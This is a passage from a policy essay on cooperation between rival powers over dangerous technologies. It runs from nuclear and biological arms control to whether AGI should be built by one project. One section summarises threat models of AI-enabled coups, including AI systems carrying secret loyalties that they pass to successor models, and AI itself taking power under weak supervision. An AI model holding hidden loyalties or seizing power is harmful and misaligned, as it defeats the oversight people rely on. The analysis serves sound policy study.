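A rival will accept a 63 per cent chance of failure if wealth will grow by half ($g=1.5$), but only about 9 per cent if wealth will grow a thousandfold. Abundance makes the gamble less attractive because both rivals have much more to lose.

This works only for goods whose supply can grow. The economist Fred Hirsch pointed out in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that some goods depend on a person's position relative to others, and an economy cannot produce more first places. In a survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998), about half of the respondents, who were connected with Harvard's public health school, said they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. The biologists who hurried to publish their protein structures were also competing to be first, and more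 research funding could not have made all of them first.

Military superiority is the most dangerous good of this kind, because one state can have it only if its rival does not. Suppose that, in the example above, seizing everything also brings a superiority worth as much to the winner as a thousandfold increase in wealth. The acceptable chance of failure then rises from 9 to 52 per cent. Abundance still lowers the acceptable risk, which would be 95 per cent if wealth grew only by half, but a gamble with a 52 per cent chance of failure is extremely dangerous.

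Growth can also pay for weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union became much richer after 1945 and spent part of the increase on tens of thousands of warheads. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that economic development makes states less interested in conquering territory but better able to fight far from home.

A state may want superiority only because it fears what its rival would do with it. Drexler has suggested that states could use AI's productive capacity to build defences strong enough to make that fear unnecessary. The rival would have to be able to check that these defences would not help in an attack, because a shield that stops every missile also lets its owner strike first without fear of retaliation.

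## When has cooperation between rivals reduced the danger, and when has it failed?

In June 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed eliminating atomic bombs. The United States wanted international controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed before controls were set up. Neither government accepted the other's sequence.

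### The Baruch Plan

The American plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and a board of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants distrusted inspection because making nuclear fuel for a power station involves many of the same steps as making a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess at a government's intentions in every mine and factory. The consultants proposed instead that an international authority run all the dangerous work. Anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever the reason.

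The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He kept most of it but added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The consultants had relied on transparency instead, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. In his speech, published as *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) estimated that a government might have a bomb within a year of seizing one of the authority's plants, which left little time for debate.

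Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later. The newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* gives the deadlines he proposed.

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| First | The authority finds the world's uranium and takes control of it. | Every government bans atomic weapons and destroys its stocks within three months. |
| Next | The United States hands over information and facilities in stages. | Every government passes laws within six months to punish violations. |
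| Last | Once the controls work, the United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has. | Governments consider how to check that everyone is complying. |

The American plan put inspection before disarmament, so the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and industry to foreigners while the United States still had the bomb. If the plan had then collapsed, the Americans would have kept their weapons and learned where the Soviet uranium was. The Soviet plan put disarmament first, so the United States would have destroyed its atomic bombs, its main counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

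Rivals can sometimes solve this problem by taking turns. If each splits a concession worth $V$ into $n$ equal steps, neither risks much more than $V/n$ at a time. Giving up atomic weapons was hard to divide into small steps. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and it would still have known how to make more after destroying them.

A better sequence of steps probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that a scientific adviser warned Moscow in October 1946 that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any verification. Stalin then approved a call for inspection bodies, but they would have come under the Security Council, where he had a veto. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

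The Americans did not compromise much either. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says that officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the plan as a whole. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific. That December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan had failed within months. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning several causes were each enough to cause it.

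### A ban that nobody could check

The Soviet Union accepted a ban on biological weapons and then broke it on an enormous scale. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It outlawed developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons but did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

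In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. The government then created Biopreparat, which carried out weapons research under cover of a civilian drug and vaccine business. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, by Cross and Carus, reports that most countries' biological weapons programmes have had fewer than 100 staff, a tiny fraction of Biopreparat's workforce.

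American intelligence still grossly underestimated the Soviet programme. Research on biological weapons looks almost the same as research on vaccines, and a fermenter can grow bacteria for either. There may be no stockpile to find, because large programmes have usually relied on factories that could make and fill weapons when ordered. Western governments had a clue in the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but they learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989.

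Many people inside the Soviet programme believed the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues dismissed Nixon's announcement as a trick. In December 1991 he visited several American sites with a Soviet delegation and found that the American weapons programme really had ended.

American deception may have encouraged the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, wrote in 2000 that the United States had used double agents to tell Moscow that it was still secretly developing biological weapons. If he is right, the deception helped to justify the largest breach of the treaty. Nobody has shown how much weight Soviet leaders gave to the false reports.

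Cross and Carus doubt that fear of a rival explains most biological weapons programmes. Scientific advisers have often wanted a programme first and looked for a military purpose later. During the Second World War, American officials used poor intelligence about German work to justify a programme that their advisers already favoured. Ovchinnikov and the Soviet institutes had money and status to gain, so they might have got their programme even if Moscow had believed Nixon.

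Inspection could at least have corrected the Soviet belief, since the Americans had closed their factories and had little to hide there. Later attempts to add inspections failed. Russia agreed in 1992 to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the arrangement broke down over access to military sites. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets and American work on defences. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is severe in biology because inspectors would have to look closely at many legitimate laboratories.

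The number of countries with offensive biological weapons programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, just after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. In 2025 the American government accused only two countries, Russia and North Korea, of having one. Cross and Carus attribute the decline mainly to the weapons' poor military value, which also made governments willing to sign a ban. They add that the convention gave governments that kept such weapons a stronger reason to hide them. The convention may therefore have made accidents more dangerous in the remaining programmes.

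### Locks for the enemy's bombs

Around 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe on aircraft flown by its allies. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, visited a base in Germany with a group of congressmen and saw armed planes guarded by one young American with a rifle. Anyone who overpowered him could have taken a working bomb. Agnew learned that Sandia, the weapons engineering laboratory, was developing a lock that would keep a weapon from arming without a code, and he promoted the idea in Washington. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks, called permissive action links, for American weapons in Europe.

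Six months later John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would copy them. The United States would be safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not fire a missile.

Governments have shared such devices in some cases but not in others. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) explains the difference by how complicated the technology is. A general could understand the first locks from a short description, and his own engineers could design one. He learned nothing from the speech about how an American warhead worked.

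Later safety systems are built into the warhead. One American design combines "strong links", which block the firing signal unless they receive a unique code, with "weak links", parts essential to a detonation that fail early in a fire. Heat or impact that destroys the strong links should already have disabled the weapon, which helps with the problem at Goldsboro, where one crash defeated several controls together. But an adviser can't say where to put these parts without knowing the warhead's layout, and much of the skill is hard to put in writing. So engineers from both countries have to work together for a long time, and each side must trust the other not to use the meetings to steal designs or find weaknesses.

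Ding compares four cases. The United States shared basic ideas with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, at the height of the Cold War. It withheld complex systems from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003. But it shared complex systems with Russia from 1994, after scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories began visiting one another and working together.

Politics could explain much of this pattern. Russia in the 1990s was poor and friendly, while accusations that China had stolen warhead designs ended American contacts with Chinese weapons laboratories. Pakistan feared that American engineers might learn how to disable its weapons. Politics explains the Soviet case less well, because the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in the middle of it. That case suggests that enemies can share a safety idea if it is simple enough. But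 the speech may not have changed Soviet practice, because Soviet leaders already wanted tight control over their weapons and might have developed locks anyway.

A lock also works only if officers use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile crew member, said that Strategic Air Command kept the launch code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 because it worried more about delay than about unauthorised launch. The Air Force has denied this.

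### Inspection by colleagues

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators closed off the leak in time. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. Nobody had passed on the lesson to the operators there, who misread their instruments until part of the core had melted.

American utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, spend weeks at a plant about every two years. They watch people work, compare the plant with the best in the industry and give it a grade. The reports are confidential, but the chief executives hear one another's grades at a private annual meeting. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

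Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. Another serious accident could have led the public to demand that every reactor close, so each company suffered from the others' carelessness. This made the hazard externality much smaller than in the race models. The companies also had little to lose by helping each other, because most had a local monopoly and did not compete for customers.

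INPO still needed outside support. For years it criticised the managers of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and several senior executives left.

A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by 1990. INPO was not solely responsible for the improvement, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO's reviews could also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid, unnoticed by INPO or the regulator, had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

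After Chernobyl, operators from East and West formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which held its founding meeting in Moscow in 1989. Soviet engineers began visiting Western plants and receiving visitors at their own, three years after their government had concealed a flaw in the control rods of the RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. WANO could put only limited pressure on a bad operator, because governments owned many of the operators and no common insurer could charge them more. The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant was already a member when the 2011 disaster happened. After the disaster, WANO decided to review every plant at least once every four years.

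Both organisations share safety information widely among operators but keep it from the public. Managers may admit more when they don't expect it to be published. But people who live near a badly run plant can't put pressure on its owner if they never see the plant's grade.

### Scientists who agreed to wait

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might spread cancer, and he postponed the work. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms.

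About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter containment for riskier ones. They also proposed using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory and ruled out a few experiments. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded.

Scientists seem to have kept to the pause even though they very much wanted to do the work. But it lasted only seven months, and few laboratories had the skills to do the experiments. The experiments also turned out to be much safer than people had feared, so Asilomar is better evidence that scientists can restrain themselves than that their restraint prevented harm. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and Soviet biologists attended while their government was setting up Biopreparat to develop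 such weapons with the same techniques.

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked colleagues not to create mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules have a "handedness", like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems use molecules that fit the natural forms to recognise and break down microbes, so they might fail against a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail too. In the worst case, mirror bacteria could spread without limit and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

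The scientists thought nobody could build such an organism for at least a decade. Some of them had hoped to make one, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who abandoned her work towards it. They did not oppose making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Meetings at Asilomar and in Paris discussed the question in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Neither the meetings nor the recommendation has legal force. Researchers also disagree about how early to stop work that could lead to mirror cells. A Chinese team reported in 2022 that it had built a mirror enzyme able to copy long stretches of genetic material. This was a step towards a mirror version of the ribosome, which makes proteins in cells. A mirror ribosome would make it easier to produce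 drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to creating a mirror bacterium.

The scientists' request is fairly easy to accept, because no laboratory is close to creating the technology and no company depends on it. Governments also have little reason to want a weapon that would kill their own people. But the danger is still theoretical, and publicising it might give someone the idea. The scientists judged that without a warning, researchers would approach the technology anyway, perhaps unaware of the danger.

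### Sharing knowledge with a rival that holds back

A competitor that is behind will rarely give up a race without getting something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a pact in which the leader shares knowledge with a competitor that agrees to drop out.

Suppose two states do research that brings useful discoveries and occasional failures, and each failure harms both. The first to make one decisive discovery wins, but neither knows in advance which discovery that will be. They agree to a pact under which only the state that is ahead does research. Each time it discovers something, it gives the other state an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. It keeps the decisive discovery for itself. If the leader stops sharing or the other state starts researching, both race from then on.

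When only the leader does research and shares its technology with the laggard, the laggard avoids the cost of research and the leader is sure to win. Failures are also half as frequent as when both do research, because the laggard receives only what the leader has already tested.

When everyday discoveries are fairly valuable and the decisive one matters a great deal, the pact may work only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one of the paper's examples, where each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being decisive, the pact holds only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race because it might win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear and stops sharing.

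Rivals can find it easier to agree when losing would do them more harm. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing to a quarter of its original value in this example, the pact fails whatever the gap between the rivals, because the leader no longer fears defeat enough to give anything away.

A leader can't always hold a pact together by paying a laggard instead of sharing knowledge with it. A laggard that accepts payments and does no research falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay it. If the laggard foresees this, it will race from the start. Shared knowledge keeps it close enough to remain a threat. For the same reason, the pact can sometimes survive poor monitoring. If the decisive discovery is probably far off, or failures are damaging, secret research may not be worthwhile for the laggard.

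The pact reduces accidents but leaves one state holding the decisive technology, and it does nothing to stop that state from abusing its power. A state that was behind and expected such abuse would see losing as much worse, so it would be harder to persuade.

Stafford and Trager compare their pact with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet drafts only forbade the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, objected to promising restraint in return for nothing. The final text therefore promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for renouncing the bomb and accepting inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, a body with no equivalent under the Biological Weapons Convention.

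The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is loose, because five states already had nuclear weapons and had also promised to work towards disarmament. Some countries gave up the bomb because an ally promised to protect them. Historians also dispute whether the United States saw the treaty as a trade, since it went on helping some countries that had not joined.

Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, but that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to do so. Help that comes with inspections may therefore be safer than the uninspected help India received. However, governments that did not want a bomb were also the most willing to sign, so the treaty itself may not explain the difference.

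Iraq and North Korea both joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, and both cheated. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency was checking its declared sites. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared nuclear work. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

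### Nuclear cooperation in 2026

The two largest nuclear powers have cut their arsenals by agreement. A 1991 treaty, START I, limited each to 6,000 strategic warheads. Its successor, New START, lowered the limit for deployed warheads to 1,550, which took effect in 2018. Relations had already improved when the governments signed START I, so the treaty may have been as much a result of their willingness to disarm as a cause of it.

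New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a chosen missile, but the host could cover them to hide their design. This let each side check the number while learning little else. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, though it said it would keep to the treaty's limits.

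New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, while President Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty and has also wanted China to take part. China, which had at least 600 warheads in 2025, has refused to join such talks while the United States and Russia have thousands. A smaller force also depends more on secrecy to survive a first strike, so inspection would be riskier for China.

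The United States and China jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016 to train people in guarding nuclear material. Official cooperation on nuclear security has since broken down, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks. Chinese and American experts still met at the centre in July 2026 for an unofficial dialogue, one of several since 2018. Thorpe argues that these meetings show how much the two sides still agree on. The meetings may also preserve personal contacts that officials could use later, but the experts can't commit their governments to anything.

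### What the successes had in common

The arrangements that worked best required no one to give up much power. A state loses little by putting locks on its bombs, and a utility earns more when its reactor runs reliably. Both therefore had reason to act on what they learned even if nobody checked. In 1946, by contrast, a government that kept a few hidden bombs could have dominated one that complied.

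Participants also managed to share some information while keeping the rest secret. McNaughton described a lock but no warhead, INPO kept its reports within the industry, and New START's inspectors counted objects without removing their covers. This is harder in biological research, because an inspector can't find out what a fermenter is for without learning a good deal about the laboratory's work.

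Where compliance was burdensome, an outside party could usually punish violators. A regulator shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, and suppliers could withhold nuclear fuel. But the Biological Weapons Convention left enforcement to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, the main offender, had a veto.

These were easier problems than ending an arms race. The locks reduced the risk of unauthorised use, but the superpowers went on to build tens of thousands more warheads, each of which could be involved in an accident or used in a war. The scientists at Asilomar and those who warned about mirror bacteria also had the advantage of acting before anyone had a finished product to protect. By contrast, Baruch made his offer ten months after Stalin had ordered a bomb.

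## Is a single project safer than several?

Rivals can cooperate by merging their work, or by staying separate and following common rules. Britain merged most of its bomb project into the American one in 1943, whereas the American utilities that founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations remained separate companies and inspected one another. A merger ends the competition between rivals, which common rules only restrain, but it also leaves nobody outside the project who could match it or expose its mistakes.

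The risk of accidents and thefts is a reason to merge projects, because one failure among many developers may be enough to harm everybody. If each of five developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of such a failure, the chance that at least one fails is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23 per cent. A single developer would be safer even if the larger scale of its work raised its risk to 20 per cent.

The risk that a developer will abuse its power is a reason to prefer several developers, because each may be able to stop the others. Suppose each developer's leader has a 10 per cent chance of trying to seize power, and every other developer has an even chance of stopping the attempt. With one developer, the chance of a successful seizure is 10 per cent. With five, any of the five leaders might try, but each would have to get past four other developers, so the chance that anyone succeeds is about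 3 per cent.

These figures are invented, and both examples assume that the developers are independent of one another. Developers that copy one another's methods tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the case for merging. The case for staying separate is also weaker when one developer has pulled far ahead, because its rivals can't stop it.

### The case for merging

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the American government should take charge of developing AGI. He thought start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese intelligence. He also wanted a technology of such military importance to be under a chain of command that answers to elected leaders and courts, rather than under a company's chief executive.

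There are further safety reasons to merge rival projects into one. A project with no close rival can stop when it builds a system it doesn't understand. It has to go through each dangerous stage of development only once, while five companies might each do so with different precautions. It can put the best safety researchers on the same problem and show all of them every accident report. With five developers, a spy who wants a model will target the one with the worst security. Foreign inspectors would also find one site easier to watch than many.

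A government that owns a project can halt it merely because something looks wrong. A regulator can usually act only when somebody has broken a rule, and with a new technology nobody knows which rules to write. A merger therefore looks much better if the realistic alternative is several companies under weak regulation.

### America's nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union detonated its first on 29 August 1949. Those four years are the closest thing in history to a test of one project's monopoly over a powerful technology.

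The United States began its nuclear monopoly with the only nuclear attacks in history, destroying Hiroshima and Nagasaki three days apart and killing more than 100,000 people. Historians still argue about whether the bombings shortened the war and saved lives. Either way, Japan could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so American leaders did not have to weigh that risk.

After the war, its nuclear monopoly gave the United States only limited control over events. In February 1948, Communists backed by Moscow took power in Czechoslovakia, and in June the Soviet Union cut the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in the middle of that year. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal defeated the blockade. The monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack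 on Western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin wanted to make one.

American leaders also held back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, but the United States launched none. This restraint is reassuring, but it is the record of only one government, which had few bombs, a war-weary public and regular elections.

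Los Alamos was not careful even when it had no nuclear rival. In August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, the physicist Harry Daghlian dropped a heavy brick onto a plutonium core and set off a brief chain reaction, and the radiation killed him. Nine months later, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a metal shell partly open around the same core. The screwdriver slipped, and he died too. The laboratory switched to remote control for such experiments only after this second accident.

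The monopoly also created new competitors. In 1946 Congress stopped officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Stalin already had a crash programme under way. It had benefited from the wartime merger of the British and American projects, because the spy Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos with the British team.

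An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test within days. Losing the monopoly made the race more intense, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb to go ahead. The United States had spent its four-year lead building more bombs, and it had no agreement to control them because the Baruch Plan had failed.

An AI monopoly might last longer than the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, because an AI that can do AI research might widen its owner's lead every month, whereas bombs don't help engineers design better bombs. It might also end much sooner, because a thief could copy a finished model and run it. Soviet engineers had Fuchs's description of the bomb, but they still needed uranium, a reactor and four years of work to build one.

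### Three designs for AI

| | National project | International laboratory | Several regulated companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race between companies | Ends within that country | Ends if members ban outside work and can enforce the ban | Continues within limits |
| Race between states | May become more intense | Ends only if every major power joins | Continues unless the rules cross borders |
| Theft | One well-guarded, very attractive target | One target, with staff from many countries | Several targets, some worse guarded than others |
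| Check on abuse of power | Courts and the legislature | Member governments watch one another | Competitors, customers and the regulator |

A national AI project would have to start differently from the Manhattan Project. As Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out, the American government began the bomb project, ran all of it and controlled the technology afterwards. Private companies already own the leading AI models and employ most of the experts, so a government would have to buy or seize these companies. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize them because he thinks a dangerous business is embedding itself in the security state. Nationalisation would take power from the owners but bring the business even closer to the security state.

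The usual model for an international laboratory is CERN, the physics centre near Geneva that twelve European governments founded in 1954. According to an article quoted in New Savanna (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos in January 2026 that he had long dreamed of an international equivalent where the best minds would take the final steps to AGI together.

Proposals that use CERN's name can have opposite effects on competition. An article in TIME proposes a Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would run the world's only advanced AI facility. Other organisations could do most kinds of AI research, but independent work towards AGI would be illegal. MAGIC is closer to the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan than to CERN, which never had a monopoly on physics. By contrast, CFG's *Building CERN for AI* describes a European laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion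 over three years and help Europe stay competitive. This laboratory would add a developer to the race. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, supports a version of the idea but doubts whether to keep using CERN's name, because so much depends on how far a project replaces existing companies.

MAGIC would need a physical site, like the plants in the Baruch Plan, and a government that seized the site might obtain a finished model.

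*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, argues for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks other people's work and does not build weapons or reactors. It cites the protection of the ozone layer, where governments agreed on a general treaty first and tightened the detailed controls later. The author would support a merger that came with a credible pause, but does not expect one.

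Rules for separate companies could limit speed directly. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) suggests that each leading developer promise to devote at least 75 per cent of its computing power to serving users, with outside evaluators checking that it does. Capability research could then use at most a quarter of the total, half the share that Gan assumes for racing laboratories. Companies could cheat by counting their own researchers as users.

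### Would one Western project slow the race?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson (Forethought, 2024) examines what would change if the West had one project instead of several, and presents arguments on both sides.

A single project would end the race between Western companies. But Hadshar and Davidson think this gain may be modest, because regulation could also restrain the companies. Competitors also sometimes push one another towards safety by examining each other's systems and publishing safety research to look responsible.

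A single project could either help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling Western chips would speed up the American project and might give it a larger lead, which would leave more time to pause later. However, China might respond by pooling its own chips, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply. A merged project might also be slow and bureaucratic. Even with a long lead, its leaders might find it hard to pause if they had justified the project as a way to beat China.

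Whether a single project would be more secure is also uncertain. It would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection, but it would attract more determined thieves. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging projects is more likely to keep models from terrorists than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive after a merger.

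They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor and less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else, and it would work more closely with the government. Its founders could write checks and balances into its charter, but the project could ignore them if it became powerful enough. Several separate companies would find competition harder to ignore, because they must compete to survive.

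They tentatively conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad", although they call the question very unclear. Their conclusion depends on their estimate that the chance of people losing control of AI is below 10 per cent. As an invented example, suppose a merger would reduce that risk by a fifth but add 5 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. For someone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad, the merger would be worth considering if the risk of losing control started at 50 per cent, because it would remove ten points, but not if it started at 5 per cent, because it would remove only one.

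They also list ways they could be wrong. Governments might fail to regulate separate companies or to secure their models. China might lack the chips to respond to an American merger. Someone might design a single project that could not escape its checks, though they had not seen a convincing plan for one. A later proposal, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), sets out seven features meant to make a project under the American government's control less dangerous.

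Some people favour an early, careful merger because they think AI development will end up in one project anyway. Hadshar and Davidson reply that rising costs may still leave room for a few developers, and that a government can get involved through contracts without taking over. A regulator could also keep the leader from getting too far ahead. For example, it might make the leader sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. That would protect competition but put powerful models in more places where somebody could steal them.

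One proposal between the extremes is a central project that only trains and tests the basic models, then gives several companies access to adapt and sell them. Another possibility is to leave the companies separate but require each to get a central body's permission before training a much more capable system. Both options centralize control over training, the most dangerous step.

### Seizing power with AI

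Anyone who wants to seize a country has so far needed other people's help. The Soviet officials who tried it in August 1991 failed partly because commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection, and they describe three ways this could happen.

The head of a state or company could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone could also build secret loyalties into AI systems that appear to serve everyone, and those systems could pass the loyalties on when they help design their successors. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

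A single project makes a coup easier in two ways. Fewer outside experts could discover an AI system's secret loyalties, and nobody else would have comparable systems to resist with. But having separate companies doesn't rule out a coup, because one of them might gain a large enough lead to attempt it alone. The remedies Davidson and his colleagues propose therefore apply to both arrangements. They include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, letting independent experts test for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems.

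No one has carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on how past coups worked and on what AI may be able to do. A commenter on the LessWrong version adds that a coup could also make it easier for AI to take power for itself, since the plotters would have to trust their AI systems and could not have many people supervise them. If so, concentrated power would increase the risk of an accident.

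Supporters of separate projects still have to explain how those projects would keep safety standards high. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning about concentrated power, concedes that decentralised development may make this harder.

### Would rivals allow a monopoly?

In 2024 an American congressional commission on China recommended a project to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a project would provoke an attack before it succeeded, because China would have a reason to stop it whether or not the Americans could control what they built. A superintelligent system, meaning one vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would endanger China if the Americans lost control of it. If they kept control, they could use it to dominate China.

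A rival state would have several ways to sabotage a bid for an AI monopoly. Spies could learn what to target, and then insiders or hackers could quietly spoil the training. If that failed, open cyberattacks could disable the cooling or power supply, and missiles could destroy the data centres. Burying the data centres would make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They expect that states that understand it will not bid for a monopoly.

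Hendrycks and his co-authors think governments would have to work to maintain the standoff. Governments would have to make clear which acts they would respond to and how, build data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from reckless groups. They would also have to let rivals check that a data centre was serving ordinary customers. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that an AI could inspect the site and report only whether it complied. If both sides trusted the AI, this would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors can learn too much.

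These conditions are hard to meet. Nobody has defined what counts as a bid for AI dominance, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. The same data center can switch from running a chatbot to training its successor within hours, and a decisive advance might come from a better method, which satellites can't detect.

Secrecy also makes the threat less useful. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends attacks that leave few signs, since training often goes wrong by itself and a victim may mistake the attack for a fault. Such an attack could slow a project down, but it would not work as a deterrent, because it would not teach the victim to expect an attack on the next project.

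Time pressure could lead a state to strike on weak evidence. Suppose that a rival's project initially has a 10 per cent chance of producing a monopoly, and sabotage would work 80 per cent of the time. Sabotage then prevents a monopoly with probability $0.1\times0.8=0.08$. If the state waits until the chance of a monopoly is 50 per cent, but by then backups and better defences have cut the success rate of sabotage to 10 per cent, the probability is only $0.5\times0.1=0.05$. A state that planned to act at all would therefore do better to act early, even though there would be a 90 per cent chance that the project would not have produced a monopoly anyway.

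Past sabotage has delayed weapons programmes more often than it has ended them. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq, which then put far more people and money into a secret programme. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and his colleagues cite as a model, appears to have destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, which Iran then replaced. China and the United States, unlike Iraq and Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A policy of sabotage might reduce the danger of an AI monopoly but increase the danger of war.

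A merger would also help the saboteurs, because they would have one project to disable instead of several.

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

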